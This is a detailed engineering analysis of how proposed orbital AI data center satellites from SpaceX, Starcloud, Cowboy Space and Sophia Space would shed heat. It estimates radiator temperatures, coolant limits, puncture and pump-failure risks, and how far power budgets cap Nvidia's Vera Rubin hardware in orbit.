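Uncrewed satellites have long shed several kilowatts of heat by radiation. Communications satellites give off 5 to 10 kilowatts and often last 15 years. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites have a shorter record, but there are thousands of them. Johnston guessed in the MCJ interview that each second-generation Starlink produces 5 to 10 kilowatts of power. According to The Next Web, the network's 10,000 satellites generate about 200 megawatts, or 20 kilowatts each. The higher figure may be the solar arrays' peak output. Each satellite gives off less heat than either figure because some of the power leaves as radio waves.

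| Hardware | Heat | Method | Record in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin computer | 7–60 W | Conduction to the satellite's skin | Continuous use possible |
| Starcloud-1 | 1 kW peak, about 80 W average | Melting material | Short runs |
| Communications satellite | 5–10 kW | Heat pipes | Continuous, for years |
| Space station's main loops | up to 70 kW | Pumped ammonia | Continuous, with repairs by astronauts |
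| Starmind AI1 | 120 kW average, 150 kW peak | Pumped liquid | Not yet flown |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 156–227 kW on the ground | Liquid and radiators planned | Not yet flown |

Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes Starmind AI1 as a 150-kilowatt satellite. The station's main loops can shed about half the heat that AI1 would give off at its peak, and less than a third of what an NVL72 would give off at full power. AI1's average load is about 1,500 times the average heat that Starcloud-1 has to radiate.

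The station took years of assembly flights and spacewalks to build, while AI1 has to unfold by itself after a single launch. AI1 is easier to design in other ways, because it has no crew, its coolant can run 40 degrees warmer, and its designers can choose an orbit that suits the radiators.

### What five years in orbit does to a radiator

Ultraviolet light damages the binders that hold many white paints together and turns the paint yellow or brown, so the surface absorbs more sunlight. Satellites in low orbit also run into atomic oxygen, which forms when ultraviolet light splits oxygen molecules in the upper atmosphere. The atoms hit the front of a satellite at nearly 8 kilometers a second and erode plastics and paint.

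NASA measured both effects with the Long Duration Exposure Facility, a satellite covered in test materials that stayed in low orbit from April 1984 to January 1990. Those almost six years are close to the planned life of an AI satellite. On the satellite's rear side, the solar absorptivity of a common white polyurethane paint roughly doubled, to about 0.5. On the front, the paint stayed white because atomic oxygen kept removing the darkened layer. Silvered Teflon on the front lost about 30 of its 127 micrometers of plastic, which was enough to lower its emissivity by a few percent.

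Z-93, a white paint with a glassy mineral binder that NASA uses on the station's radiators, hardly changed. Darkening also matters less on an edge-on radiator, because it receives so little sunlight. If the example panel were tilted ten degrees from edge-on and its absorptivity rose from 0.2 to 0.5, it would lose about 8% of its cooling. Atomic oxygen is also much scarcer at 600 kilometers than at the station's altitude of about 400.

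Punctures are more dangerous than worn coatings. The exposure satellite returned with more than 30,000 impact marks visible to the naked eye on about 130 square meters of surface. The largest was about half a centimeter wide. A crater in solid metal is usually about half as deep as it is wide, so that impact would have pierced most coolant tubes. But nearly all the other marks were far smaller, and tubes take up only part of a radiator's surface, so there should be far fewer leaks than marks.

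In December 2022, a hole less than a millimeter wide opened in the radiator piping of Soyuz MS-22, a Russian crew capsule docked at the station, and its coolant sprayed into space within hours. The Russian space agency blamed a micrometeoroid and sent up an empty capsule to bring the crew home. In February 2023, a Russian cargo ship at the station also lost its coolant.

Builders can use thicker tubes or put a thin metal sheet a short distance in front of them. A fast particle shatters when it hits the sheet, and the fragments spread out before they reach the tube. Each of the station's radiators also has two separate flow paths, with valves that can shut off a damaged one. The main system has twelve paths, so losing one removes about a twelfth of its radiator capacity.

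According to Turyshev's puncture formula, a radiator that can expect one puncture during its mission has a 37% chance of keeping enough cooling. Using these valves to divide it into twelve sections, with enough spare area to lose two, raises that chance to about 92%. This requires 20% more radiator, plus the valves and sensors. The valves also have to close before a leak drains coolant from the rest of the loop, or the satellite needs a tank to replace what it loses. The station carries about 290 kilograms of spare ammonia for each main loop.

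Pump bearings wear out even if nothing hits the pump. NASA gives a pump speed of 14,000 revolutions a minute for one of the main loops, which adds up to about 37 billion turns in five years. Particles from elsewhere in the loop can also damage the bearings or jam a valve. Filters and spare pumps help, but the spares need valves to keep coolant from flowing backward through the idle ones. Spares that share one controller or power supply can still fail together, which is a reason to build two complete loops where the mass allows.

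Repeated heating and cooling strains joints, hoses and glued layers because different materials expand by different amounts. The station completes about 28,000 orbits in five years, and its radiators warm and cool on most of them. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 kilometers has only about 7,000 eclipses in that time, but if its chips stop during each one, the radiator and the solder joints under the GPUs cool each time.

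## Can the SpaceX satellite cool a full Vera Rubin rack?

SpaceX's Starmind AI1 could probably cool a Vera Rubin rack running at about half power, but not at full power. The ground version of the rack draws up to 227 kilowatts. With coolant as warm as Nvidia allows on the ground, the satellite's 110 square meters of radiator would shed about 102 kilowatts. Warmer coolant could raise that to around 120 kilowatts, the average computing load SpaceX gives for AI1.

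### What is in Kyber Galaxy

Kyber Galaxy, the orbital version, has the same 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs as the ground rack. Nvidia (2026) describes a "cableless" midplane, a circuit board that carries the fast NVLink connections between the GPUs. The ground rack uses a spine for this, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA's Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). In Kyber Galaxy, 18 compute blades and nine switch blades plug into the midplane, so each compute blade has four GPUs and two CPUs.

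Removing the cables saves space and leaves fewer loose parts to shake during launch, but the midplane could be hard to make. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relays a report from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis that midplane problems have delayed Nvidia's 144-GPU ground rack. Kyber Galaxy connects half as many GPUs, so its board may be simpler. If the two boards have the same fault, though, Nvidia has less time to fix it in Kyber Galaxy, which it wants to launch in 2027.

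Nvidia wants the space version to have a third of the ground rack's mass and volume. Its vice president Ian Buck told reporters that the space version weighs about half a metric ton. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* says it is unclear whether that weight includes the radiators and solar arrays, while GeekRadar takes the one-third targets to cover only the computer. GeekRadar is almost certainly right, because AI1's radiator alone would weigh about 730 kilograms if it weighed 6.6 kilograms per square meter, as a traditional radiator panel does.

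Liquid loops carry the heat from the chips to radiators that unfold in orbit. If the coolant warms by ten degrees passing through the computer, removing 120 kilowatts takes about 3.1 kilograms of Nvidia's water mixture a second, and removing 227 kilowatts takes 5.9. The ground rack needs the same flow for the same heat, but Kyber Galaxy has a third of the room for hoses, connectors and channels, and narrower channels would need stronger pumps.

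Voltgrid News also lists low-outgassing materials among the design's features. Many plastics and glues slowly release vapor in a vacuum, which can condense on colder parts of the satellite. A film on the radiator could darken in sunlight and make the surface absorb more heat, while a film on the solar cells would reduce their output.

### What SpaceX has said about AI1

SpaceX presented AI1 as a draft design in a video, which Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026) covered on the evening of 8 June, US time. Musk appeared in the video with Ian Dahl, whom Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) identifies as SpaceX's director of satellite engineering.

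| Feature | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Computing load | 120 kW average, 150 kW peak |
| Solar array | 150 kW, at 250 W/m² |
| Radiator | 110 m², unfolding, filled with liquid |
| Heat shed by the radiator | about 1,400 W/m² |
| Size when unfolded | 20 by 70 m |
| Altitude | about 600 km |
| Protection | Spare pumping loops, shielding against micrometeoroids |

Most of these figures appear in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing* and, a month later, in Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*. The solar and radiator outputs per square meter come from the video, which also gives a wider altitude range of 600 to 800 kilometers.

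The design had already changed before June. A news article reposted by the blogger paserbyp notes that an earlier rendering suggested a span of about 170 meters. The main numbers have not changed since June, and SpaceX gives the same computing load and size on its page about the satellites.

AI1's solar array covers 600 square meters, about 5.5 times the area of its radiator. If the radiator were sized to run at 45 °C, the ratio would be closer to 3.7. So SpaceX must be planning to run the radiator hotter than that, unless it has made the radiator too small.

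### How hot would the radiator have to run?

The 110 square meters could be the area of one side of the panels or the total area of their radiating faces. In the first case, if both faces radiate, AI1 has 220 square meters of radiating surface. The table applies the radiation law to both readings, with an emissivity of 0.9. As in the one-kilowatt example, each square meter of face absorbs 60 watts, nearly all of it infrared from Earth.

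| What 110 m² measures | Absorbed heat | Surface at 120 kW | Surface at 150 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels with two radiating faces | None | 48 °C | 67 °C |
| Panels with two radiating faces | 60 W/m² | 57 °C | 74 °C |
| All radiating surface | None | 109 °C | 131 °C |
| All radiating surface | 60 W/m² | 114 °C | 136 °C |

SpaceX's own description suggests that the 110 square meters refers to panel size. *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today* (2026), a transcript of the video, describes double-sided radiators that stand "knife edge to the sun" and shed about 1,400 watts per square meter. At that rate, 110 square meters would shed about 154 kilowatts, just above the peak load.

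The temperatures settle which reading is right, since the multiplication gives the same answer on both. To radiate 1,400 watts from every square meter of surface, the radiator would have to be at 134 °C, far hotter than the chips. That would take a heat pump, and SpaceX doesn't mention one. A panel that radiates 700 watts per square meter from each face has to be at only 69 °C with no absorbed heat, or 76 °C with the 60 watts.

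The 1,400 watts may instead be what the panel emits before subtracting the heat it absorbs. In that case AI1 could shed about 141 kilowatts at 69 °C, a little less than its peak load.

In the video, SpaceX calls 1,400 watts per square meter "a very achievable goal" and expects to exceed it. That is more than nine times the rating of the space station's main radiators, but those run much colder and have to allow for more absorbed heat. AI1's panel breaks no physical limit, but it is less clear whether the computer can work with coolant as hot as the panel needs.

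### Can the chips accept coolant that warm?

If coolant enters the computer at Nvidia's ground limit of 45 °C, the radiator's surface is also at about 45 °C, as in the one-kilowatt example. Each square meter of AI1's panels would then shed 926 watts of computer heat, and the whole radiator would shed 102 kilowatts.

To shed 120 kilowatts, the surface has to be at 57 °C, so the coolant would enter the computer at about that temperature, 12 degrees above Nvidia's limit for the ground rack, and leave at 67 °C. At a steady 150 kilowatts, the coolant would enter at 74 °C and leave at 84 °C. GPUs start throttling at about 84 °C, so almost no temperature difference would remain to draw heat out of the chips.

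Chips running at lower power can tolerate warmer coolant. Suppose that at full power they need the outgoing coolant to be roughly 30 degrees below a throttling temperature of 85 °C, and that this difference shrinks in proportion to the rack's power. At 120 kilowatts instead of 227, they would need only 16 degrees, so the coolant could leave at 69 °C. The radiator would cool it to about 57 °C before it returned to the chips, which is just enough.

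On these assumptions, AI1 can run continuously at up to about 123 kilowatts before its radiator has to be hotter than the chips can tolerate. The match with SpaceX's average of 120 kilowatts is partly luck, because the 30 degrees is an estimate and Nvidia hasn't given a temperature limit for the Rubin chip. But it makes 120 kilowatts look realistic for continuous use, provided Nvidia approves its cold plates, hoses and memory for warmer coolant.

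The limit of 123 kilowatts includes no safety margin. A warm solar array filling a tenth of the radiator's view would add about 57 watts of absorbed heat per square meter, lowering the limit to roughly 113 kilowatts. A darkened coating or a punctured section would lower it further.

AI1 could still exceed its limit briefly, because a large panel takes time to warm up. If the panel weighs 6.6 kilograms per square meter and is mostly aluminum, a one-minute burst at 150 kilowatts would warm it by less than three degrees. After seven minutes it would be about 11 degrees warmer, and the chips would probably have to slow down. SpaceX describes 150 kilowatts as the peak power and 120 as the sustained power in its video, which is consistent with short bursts.

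### Do 3.6 exaflops fit into 150 kilowatts?

Nvidia says Kyber Galaxy delivers up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite, or 3.6 billion billion calculations a second, in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format. That is 50 petaflops for each of the 72 GPUs, the Rubin GPU's full rated speed on the ground. GeekRadar notes that 3.6 exaflops is a peak figure and that Nvidia has published no sustained result for a working satellite.

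SpaceX sized AI1 with an older rack in mind. In the video, it compares the satellite's 150 kilowatts with the peak draw of about 140 kilowatts for the GB300, a 72-GPU rack from Nvidia's previous generation. SpaceX says a GB300 rarely reaches that peak and that 120 kilowatts is a more reasonable average. It named both the GB300 and Rubin chips as possible payloads, but their power needs differ.

Nvidia rates the Vera Rubin rack at 156, 187 or 227 kilowatts, depending on its power setting. If its average draw is the same fraction of its maximum as SpaceX gives for the GB300, the rack would average about 134, 160 or 195 kilowatts, all above AI1's average of 120.

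Voltgrid News concludes that the satellite's power budget will limit how hard the 72 GPUs can run. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much. If the 61 kilowatts or so that the ground rack uses outside its GPUs stay the same in orbit, the GPUs' share works out as follows:

| Total power | Power per GPU | Estimated speed | Estimated peak for 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 kW | 2.3 kW | 100% | 3.6 exaflops |
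| 150 kW | 1.24 kW | about 73% | about 2.6 exaflops |
| 120 kW | 0.82 kW | about 58% | about 2.1 exaflops |

The speeds are based on the assumption that voltage falls by half a percent for every 1% cut in clock speed, as in the earlier example of a 20% slower chip. Real chips have a minimum voltage and leak some current at any speed, so a GPU at 0.82 kilowatts might be slower than this. But the CPUs and switches would probably use less power too, because slower GPUs would give them less work.

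The operator could also switch off some of the blades and run the rest at full speed. If power falls in proportion to the number of blades, 120 kilowatts would run about 38 GPUs, with a peak of 1.9 exaflops. That is only slightly less than the peak with all 72 slowed, but the running chips would produce as much heat per square centimeter as on the ground and would need cooler coolant than slowed chips. The radiator couldn't keep the coolant that cool while shedding 120 kilowatts, so slowing all the GPUs suits AI1 better.

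A slower clock delays text generation less than these peak figures suggest, so AI1 might answer well over half as many requests as a ground rack, even with little more than half the peak speed. Nvidia would have to publish measurements at 120 kilowatts for anyone to know.

SpaceX could instead build a larger satellite. Running the rack at 227 kilowatts with 45 °C coolant would require a solar array one and a half times the size of AI1's and a radiator more than twice the size. Nvidia and SpaceX may also have found ways to cut the rack's power, since they describe the version for Starmind as "optimized", but neither has given a figure.

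### What outside engineers think

In June, Rodak's *The Math Behind SpaceX's AI1* called the satellite a "thermodynamic paradox". Rodak calculates that a 110-square-meter radiator would have to be at about 134 °C to shed 150 kilowatts, and points out that a radiator hotter than the chips can't cool them by itself. SpaceX would then need large heat pumps, which would use tens of kilowatts and make the satellite less reliable.

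The calculation counts only one face of the panel, although Rodak describes the radiator as dual-sided. Counting both faces gives about 69 °C by the same method, which resolves the paradox. Rodak is still right that 150 kilowatts is too much for continuous use. Even 69 °C leaves too little margin for the temperature drops between the chips and the radiator, and the calculation omits infrared radiation from Earth.

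Rodak also warns that one tiny puncture would drain the loop and destroy the computer within minutes. That would be true of a satellite with a single loop and no valves. SpaceX says AI1 has redundant pumping loops and shielding, though it hasn't said how many sections the radiator has. If a puncture emptied half the radiator and the other half could still take heat from every chip, AI1 could keep running at about 68 kilowatts, by the same estimate that gives 123 kilowatts for the whole radiator.

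A radiator sheds far less heat per square meter than a GPU produces, and an article on the space news site SpaceWar raises this as a broader objection. But the radiator can be much larger than the chip, because the coolant spreads the heat. The article was also responding to a filing in which SpaceX proposed heat pipes, whereas AI1 uses pumped liquid.

Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, is more concerned about reliability. In the article reposted by paserbyp, he says most satellites avoid pumped cooling because of its mass and power needs, and he expects "a relatively high failure rate" compared with SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites. The pump failures on the space station support his concern. SpaceX could fit more or better pumps, but a second cooling loop would help only if it could handle most of the heat alone.

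Lewis also expects SpaceX to use ammonia, because water freezes and boils at unsuitable temperatures. Freezing is the better reason to avoid water, since the pressure in a sealed loop should prevent boiling. If SpaceX used ammonia only in the radiator and kept Nvidia's water mixture at the chips, a five-degree drop between the two loops would lower the steady limit from about 123 kilowatts to 116.

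Musk answers such doubts by saying that SpaceX already does this kind of work. According to Tom's Hardware, he told SpaceNews in March that it was "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space", referring to more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. In June, he said that AI1 needs no "magic" and is much simpler than a Starlink satellite, which has several kinds of complicated antenna.

Starlink is good evidence that SpaceX can build satellites in large numbers and keep them at a safe temperature. But the highest power estimate for a current Starlink satellite, 20 kilowatts, is only a sixth of AI1's average load. AI1 has fewer antennas but adds pumps, valves and a radiator that has to unfold without leaking.

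According to the video, AI1's radiators are about the same size as the solar arrays on a Starlink V3 satellite, the newest generation. SpaceX plans to reuse the V3 solar technology. *SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue* (Hill, 2026) reports that SpaceX deployed the 26 V3 satellites aboard Starship in September. Those satellites can show whether SpaceX's large panels unfold reliably. But a solar panel only needs flexible wires across its hinges, while a liquid radiator needs hoses or joints that stay sealed for years.

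### When could it fly?

Nvidia and SpaceX aim to launch the first Kyber Galaxy in 2027. Notebookcheck reported in July that SpaceX planned to fly AI1 prototypes in early 2027 and start volume production later that year. On its page, SpaceX gives late 2027 as the earliest date for building and deploying thousands of satellites, while according to the article reposted by paserbyp, the first could launch "as early as 2028". The early prototypes may not carry Kyber Galaxy, since SpaceX says AI1 can take chips from any supplier.

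In the video, Musk set a much more ambitious target, which is for SpaceX to be launching AI satellites at a rate of one gigawatt of computing a year by the end of 2027. At 120 kilowatts each, that is about 8,300 satellites a year, or 23 a day. Musk called the target a best guess rather than a promise and told viewers to take it with a grain of salt.

The satellites depend on Starship, SpaceX's very large reusable rocket. It first reached orbit in September, but an engine problem cut the mission short. *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time* (Jewett, 2026) reports that SpaceX caught the rocket's returning upper part after an orbital flight in November. The catch was a necessary step toward full reuse, but SpaceX also has to fly the same vehicles again quickly and often.

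In late November, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave SpaceX the main regulatory approval it needed, clearing it to launch up to 1 million data center satellites (Riley, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*). SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by 2033 and all of them by 2040 (MadRobot, 2026, *SpaceX wins US approval to launch 1 million AI data centre satellites*). It still needs approval for its debris plans above 600 kilometers, so AI1's planned altitude is at the limit of what SpaceX can use now.

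Nvidia has not published Kyber Galaxy's power draw, price or exact launch date. SpaceX has not published which coolant the satellite uses, the coolant's temperature, or how many radiator sections its valves can isolate.

The most useful missing number is the highest coolant temperature Kyber Galaxy can run with. Each degree above Nvidia's ground limit would let AI1's radiator shed about 1.5 kilowatts more. A test before launch could find this maximum by running the computer at 120 kilowatts and gradually warming the coolant until the chips throttled.

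## How do the other partners plan to shed the heat?

Starcloud and Aetherflux, two of the six partners Nvidia named in March 2026, plan satellites with enough power for Vera Rubin hardware and intend to cool them with large radiators. Sophia Space is developing thin tiles that radiate heat from their backs without pumps, but each tile can run only a few small processors. Kepler Communications and Planet fly computers so small that a satellite can cool them through its own skin. The sixth partner, Axiom Space, is building a private space station.

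### What each company flies

In its March release, Nvidia says the six companies are using its "accelerated computing platforms" in orbit and on the ground, a phrase that covers its whole catalog, not just the Space-1 module. Aetherflux names Space-1 in its statement, while Kepler and Sophia name the much smaller Jetson Orin. Planet and Starcloud name no processor, and Axiom is listed without a statement. Dataconomy (2026) wrongly reported that Space-1 "includes" the Thor and Jetson chips, which Nvidia sells separately.

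Payload's *Starcloud Announces $250M Series A Extension*, about an August funding round, notes that Nvidia still had to build the chip. There was no Space-1 module to deploy, so any report that all six companies had deployed it is wrong.

Kepler's satellites relay data for other spacecraft. According to Sacra's *Starcloud compute at source*, Kepler put 40 Jetson Orin modules into service across ten satellites in March 2026, an average of four each. Four Jetsons draw at most 240 watts, which a body panel 80 centimeters square could radiate at 20 °C. Kepler uses the modules to manage and route its data traffic, so it has no obvious need for a computer that gives off 50 times as much heat.

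Planet photographs the Earth, and its larger computing plans involve Google rather than Nvidia. Michigan Public reports that Planet and Google will launch two prototypes in early 2027 for Project Suncatcher, a proposed cluster of 81 satellites. Suncatcher would use Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. This may explain why Nvidia's later list of orbital data center partners leaves out Planet and adds Firefly Aerospace, Muon Space and Vast.

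Axiom is on both lists. A computer inside a crewed station could pass its heat to the station's cooling loops, as Hewlett Packard Enterprise's servers did, but Nvidia's release doesn't specify what Axiom would fly or where.

### Starcloud's unfolding radiators

Starcloud's next satellite, Starcloud-2, is meant to compute continuously rather than in short bursts like Starcloud-1. It will generate about 8 kilowatts. In April the company planned to launch it in October 2026, but the date slipped. By August, Starcloud had booked two of these satellites on 2027 rideshare flights, which carry many customers' satellites at once (Dina, 2026, *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*). Starcloud-2's radiator has therefore not yet flown.

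An unfolding radiator is a stack of flat panels that lie against the satellite during launch. In orbit, springs or motors swing the panels out so both faces can radiate, and coolant reaches them through flexible hoses or rotating joints at the hinges. Under the conditions of the one-kilowatt example, shedding 8 kilowatts takes 8.6 square meters of panel, or six panels 1.2 meters square. Radiators fixed flat to the body would need about 17 square meters, nearly three times the surface area of a cube one meter on a side.

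Communications satellites already shed this much heat, but Starcloud-2 has to collect it from a few chips and pump it across hinges that must not leak. If the satellite runs at full load for months, it will be better evidence that GPUs can be cooled in orbit than anything flown so far.

The GPUs and cooling equipment of the next model, Starcloud-3, will have a combined power of 200 kilowatts, according to *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (Deutscher, 2026). That is 25 times the power of Starcloud-2 and nearly three times what the space station's main loops can shed. Shedding that much heat at 45 °C would take about 216 square meters of radiator panel.

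With a radiator that size, Starcloud-3, unlike SpaceX's AI1, could run a Vera Rubin rack in MaxQ mode, which draws 187 kilowatts, using coolant no warmer than Nvidia allows on the ground. But that would leave only 13 kilowatts for pumps, lasers and everything else, and the radiator would have no spare capacity to make up for dirt, damage or a warm solar array nearby.

Starcloud eventually wants 88,000 satellites with a total power of 20 gigawatts. That is about 227 kilowatts each, which matches the top rating of the Vera Rubin rack. The match may be a coincidence, but 200-kilowatt satellites would total only 17.6 gigawatts, so the company may have a slightly larger model in mind. GeekWire reports that Starcloud is building production lines for Starcloud-3 in a new factory in Woodinville, Washington. Dina points out that the company has yet to secure the rockets.

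Deutscher also reports Starcloud's argument, much like SpaceX's, that computers in orbit don't need the complicated cooling systems of a data center on the ground. But a pumped loop with hinged joints, spare pumps and a radiator the size of a tennis court is complicated too, and nobody will be there to fix it.

### Aetherflux turns a rocket stage into a data center

Aetherflux set out to collect solar power in orbit and beam it to the ground. In May it renamed itself Cowboy Space and added data centers and rockets to its plans, as Via Satellite's *Aetherflux Rebrands as Cowboy Space, Expanding Plans to In-Orbit Compute and Launch* (2026) reported. The upper stage of the company's rocket would also be its satellite. Most upper stages have no use after delivering a satellite, but this one would stay in orbit, unfold solar panels and start computing.

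The most detailed public description is a slide deck that Yaffe (2026), the company's chief operating officer, filed with the Federal Communications Commission in June. It describes up to 20,000 satellites in dawn-dusk orbits at 700 to 1,000 kilometers. Each satellite would have one megawatt of computing, 792 GPUs and 60-meter solar wings. For cooling, the deck lists "radiators" but doesn't specify their area, temperature or coolant.

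By the radiation law, shedding a megawatt at 45 °C takes roughly 1,080 square meters of two-faced panel, nearly ten times the area of AI1's radiator. The skin of the rocket stage is too small to do this. Data Center Frontier's *Cowboy Space and the Case for Orbital AI Data Centers* predicts a rocket smaller than SpaceX's Starship, which is 9 meters wide. Even a cylinder of that width would have to be 76 meters long to provide the 2,160 square meters of outward-facing surface, compared with 86 meters for the whole rocket, called Big Iron, and sunlight would heat one side of it. So Cowboy must either unfold very large radiators or run smaller ones much hotter than ordinary coolant loops allow.

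The solar array is even larger. At AI1's 250 watts per square meter, it would cover 4,000 square meters, so two wings 60 meters long would each be 33 meters wide. More efficient cells could reduce the width to about 23 meters.

One megawatt seems too little to run 792 GPUs if they are Rubin chips. Converge Digest's *Cowboy Space Raises $275M to Build AI Data Centers in Orbit* reports that Cowboy is working with Nvidia on Space-1 modules. If each module has four GPUs and draws 8 to 13 kilowatts, as estimated earlier, 792 GPUs would need 1.6 to 2.6 megawatts. One megawatt would provide only 1.26 kilowatts per GPU, about the same as in Nvidia's older DGX H100, which draws 10.2 kilowatts for eight GPUs. Cowboy may have based the GPU count on older chips, or it may intend to run Rubin chips well below full speed. The deck describes the satellite as "hardware agnostic", so the design doesn't depend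 on a particular chip.

Cowboy scheduled its first satellite for October 2026, to test beaming power to the ground, and plans to fly a GPU in the first half of 2027. The GPU will run in bursts with pauses between them ("duty cycled"). The flight should show how particle radiation affects the chip, but like Starcloud-1 it won't test continuous cooling. Cowboy aims to launch its Big Iron rocket for the first time in late 2028 (Wall, 2026, *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers*).

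### A station four kilometers across

Starcloud's most ambitious proposal is a 5-gigawatt station with solar and cooling panels about 4 kilometers long and wide. Deutscher describes what is probably the same design, now called Starcloud-4, as a cylinder attached to a 2.5-square-mile solar array. That area is almost certainly a mistake for 2.5 miles (4 kilometers) on each side. To produce 5 gigawatts, a 2.5-square-mile array would have to convert 57% of the sunlight, more than any solar cell can convert, while a 4-kilometer square would need to convert 23%.

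Starcloud's proposal also has enough room for its radiators, which would need much less than the 16 square kilometers its solar array covers. Under the conditions of the one-kilowatt example, radiating 5 gigawatts takes 5.4 square kilometers of panel. If an array at 60 °C filled a fifth of each face's view, its heat would raise that to about 7.1 square kilometers. Without that extra heat, a radiator at 20 °C would need 7.9.

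Getting the heat to the radiators is much harder. With Nvidia's water mixture and a ten-degree temperature rise, moving 5 gigawatts of heat takes about 130 metric tons of coolant a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool every 19 seconds. Boiling ammonia would cut the flow to a tenth or less, but nobody has run a two-phase loop in orbit anywhere near this scale.

Starcloud's coolant would also have to travel far. The company wants to house the servers in container-shaped modules with liquid cooling. If the modules formed a line 4 kilometers long, each meter of the line would give off 1.25 megawatts of heat and need a one-meter-wide strip of radiator extending 675 meters to either side, compared with 23 meters for the length of the space station's main radiators. Longer pipes cause more friction, so the pumps would need more power or the pipes would have to be wider.

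A radiator of 5.4 square kilometers would leak routinely. The station's six main radiators have 475 square meters of panel, and if an area that size sprang one leak every ten years, the larger radiator would spring about three a day. The builder could limit the damage by dividing it into sections of 40 square meters, the size of one flow path on the station. After five years without repairs, about 4% of the sections would be empty, which is tolerable. But the design would need about 136,000 sections, each with its own valves and leak sensors.

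Olivier de Weck, a professor of astronautics at MIT, told Michigan Public that even a 100-megawatt data center in orbit would have to be 500 to 1,000 times the size of the space station. He considers that feasible, but "certainly not in three years". Starcloud's station would have 50 times the power of that data center, and robots or astronauts would have to assemble it from many launches. The company's schedule reflects this difficulty, since it plans to mass-produce separate satellites first.

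### Many satellites or one?

Dividing a data center among many satellites doesn't reduce the total radiator area, because each kilowatt needs the same area wherever it is. A fleet with 5 gigawatts of computing would also have as many leaks as the station. But the coolant would travel meters rather than hundreds of meters, and a failed pump or valve would disable one satellite at most. Each satellite could unfold by itself after launch, with no assembly in orbit.

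Satellites can fly fairly close together without heating each other much. A neighboring satellite with 100 square meters of surface fills only about 0.3% of a radiator's view from 100 meters away.

Rebekah Reed, a former NASA official at Harvard's Belfer Center, told Michigan Public that the size of the radiators and solar arrays leads to either very large satellites or very large constellations. The drawback of a constellation is that chips on different satellites have to exchange data by laser, and light takes more than three microseconds to cross a kilometer. If the satellites were far apart, chips working on the same calculation would spend much of their time waiting for data, so Google wants to fly Suncatcher's satellites in a tight cluster.

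Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, which is the best argument for a giant station. Inference usually needs far fewer, and a satellite with 72 linked GPUs can answer requests alone. Data Center Frontier notes that a failed request is easy to repeat, whereas a fault can disrupt a whole training run. A satellite with about one rack seems a sensible size for inference, because it can run big models and a single launch can carry its folded radiator.

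The University of Pennsylvania's tether design is a compromise between a swarm and a station. Penn Engineering's *Powering AI from Space, at Scale* describes a cable that hangs vertically in orbit and carries thousands of nodes. Gravity pulls harder on the lower end, and the orbital motion pulls the upper end outward, so the cable stays taut without thrusters. No coolant has to flow along the cable. The nodes stay in fixed positions, so they can exchange data over short distances.

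### Sophia's tiles

Sophia Space wants to avoid pumps and separate radiators. Payload's *Sophia Space Raises $10M for Build Orbital Data Center Tech* describes the company's product, TILE, as a one-square-meter panel, one centimeter thick, with solar cells on one side and room for four Jetson Orins inside. A heat spreader carries heat from the processors to an aluminum radiator on the dark side. The design has no liquid to leak or freeze, and if debris hits one tile, the others keep working.

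Cosmic Log's *Sophia Space wins a patent for cool orbital data centers* (2026) instead describes the tiles as four inches square, with four processors each. A tile that small can't power four Jetsons. Only 14 watts of sunlight fall on it, and the best solar cells would turn that into about 4 watts, too little for even one Jetson at its lowest setting. AIAA's *Space-based Data Centers Patent Obtained by Sophia Space, Caltech* (2026) gives their size as one meter by one meter, as Payload does.

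Sunlight limits a tile's power more than cooling does. In a dawn-dusk orbit, a tile that faces the Sun is roughly edge-on to Earth, so its dark side at 45 °C can shed 463 watts of computer heat, the same as one face of the example radiator. The solar side produces only about 250 watts with ordinary silicon cells and 360 with the more expensive stacked ones.

The solar side also gets hot, and the tile is so thin that this heat can easily reach the processors. Suppose the cells absorb 90% of the sunlight, both faces have an emissivity of 0.9, and each face absorbs 60 watts per square metre from Earth. If heat flows freely through the tile, both sides settle at about 66 °C. The cells' efficiency doesn't affect this temperature, because the processors turn the electricity back into heat inside the same tile.

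The builder could put insulation between the two sides. With 400 watts of computing, the dark side would then run at a comfortable 35 °C, but the solar cells could radiate only from the front and would heat to about 90 °C, which lowers their output. Letting some heat flow between the sides is probably better. At 66 °C, silicon cells would lose about 4% of their output compared with an ordinary array at 55 °C, but the satellite would not need a separate radiator, which would otherwise make up about a fifth of its total panel area.

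Sophia's chief executive, Rob DeMillo, told Payload that a tile can use 92% of its electricity for computing, compared with 66 to 72% for systems with active heat pumps. The lower range is plausible for a heat pump, since the one that van Gerner and colleagues tested would leave 70% for computing. But Starcloud and SpaceX plan to use liquid loops, whose pumps need only about 1% of the power. The tile's main advantage over those designs is reliability rather than efficiency.

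DeMillo also said that an array of about 2,500 tiles would provide one megawatt and fold up inside the nose cone of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. Each tile would have to produce 400 watts, or 29% of the sunlight that falls on it. With a realistic allowance for gaps and heating, 2,500 tiles would produce closer to 0.9 megawatts with stacked cells and about 0.6 with silicon. Fitting the array in the nose cone looks easier than reaching one megawatt, since the tiles would form a stack 25 meters high that could be split into a few columns. But according to Dina, Falcon 9 retires in 2028, about when Sophia expects to have tested its first complete tile in orbit.

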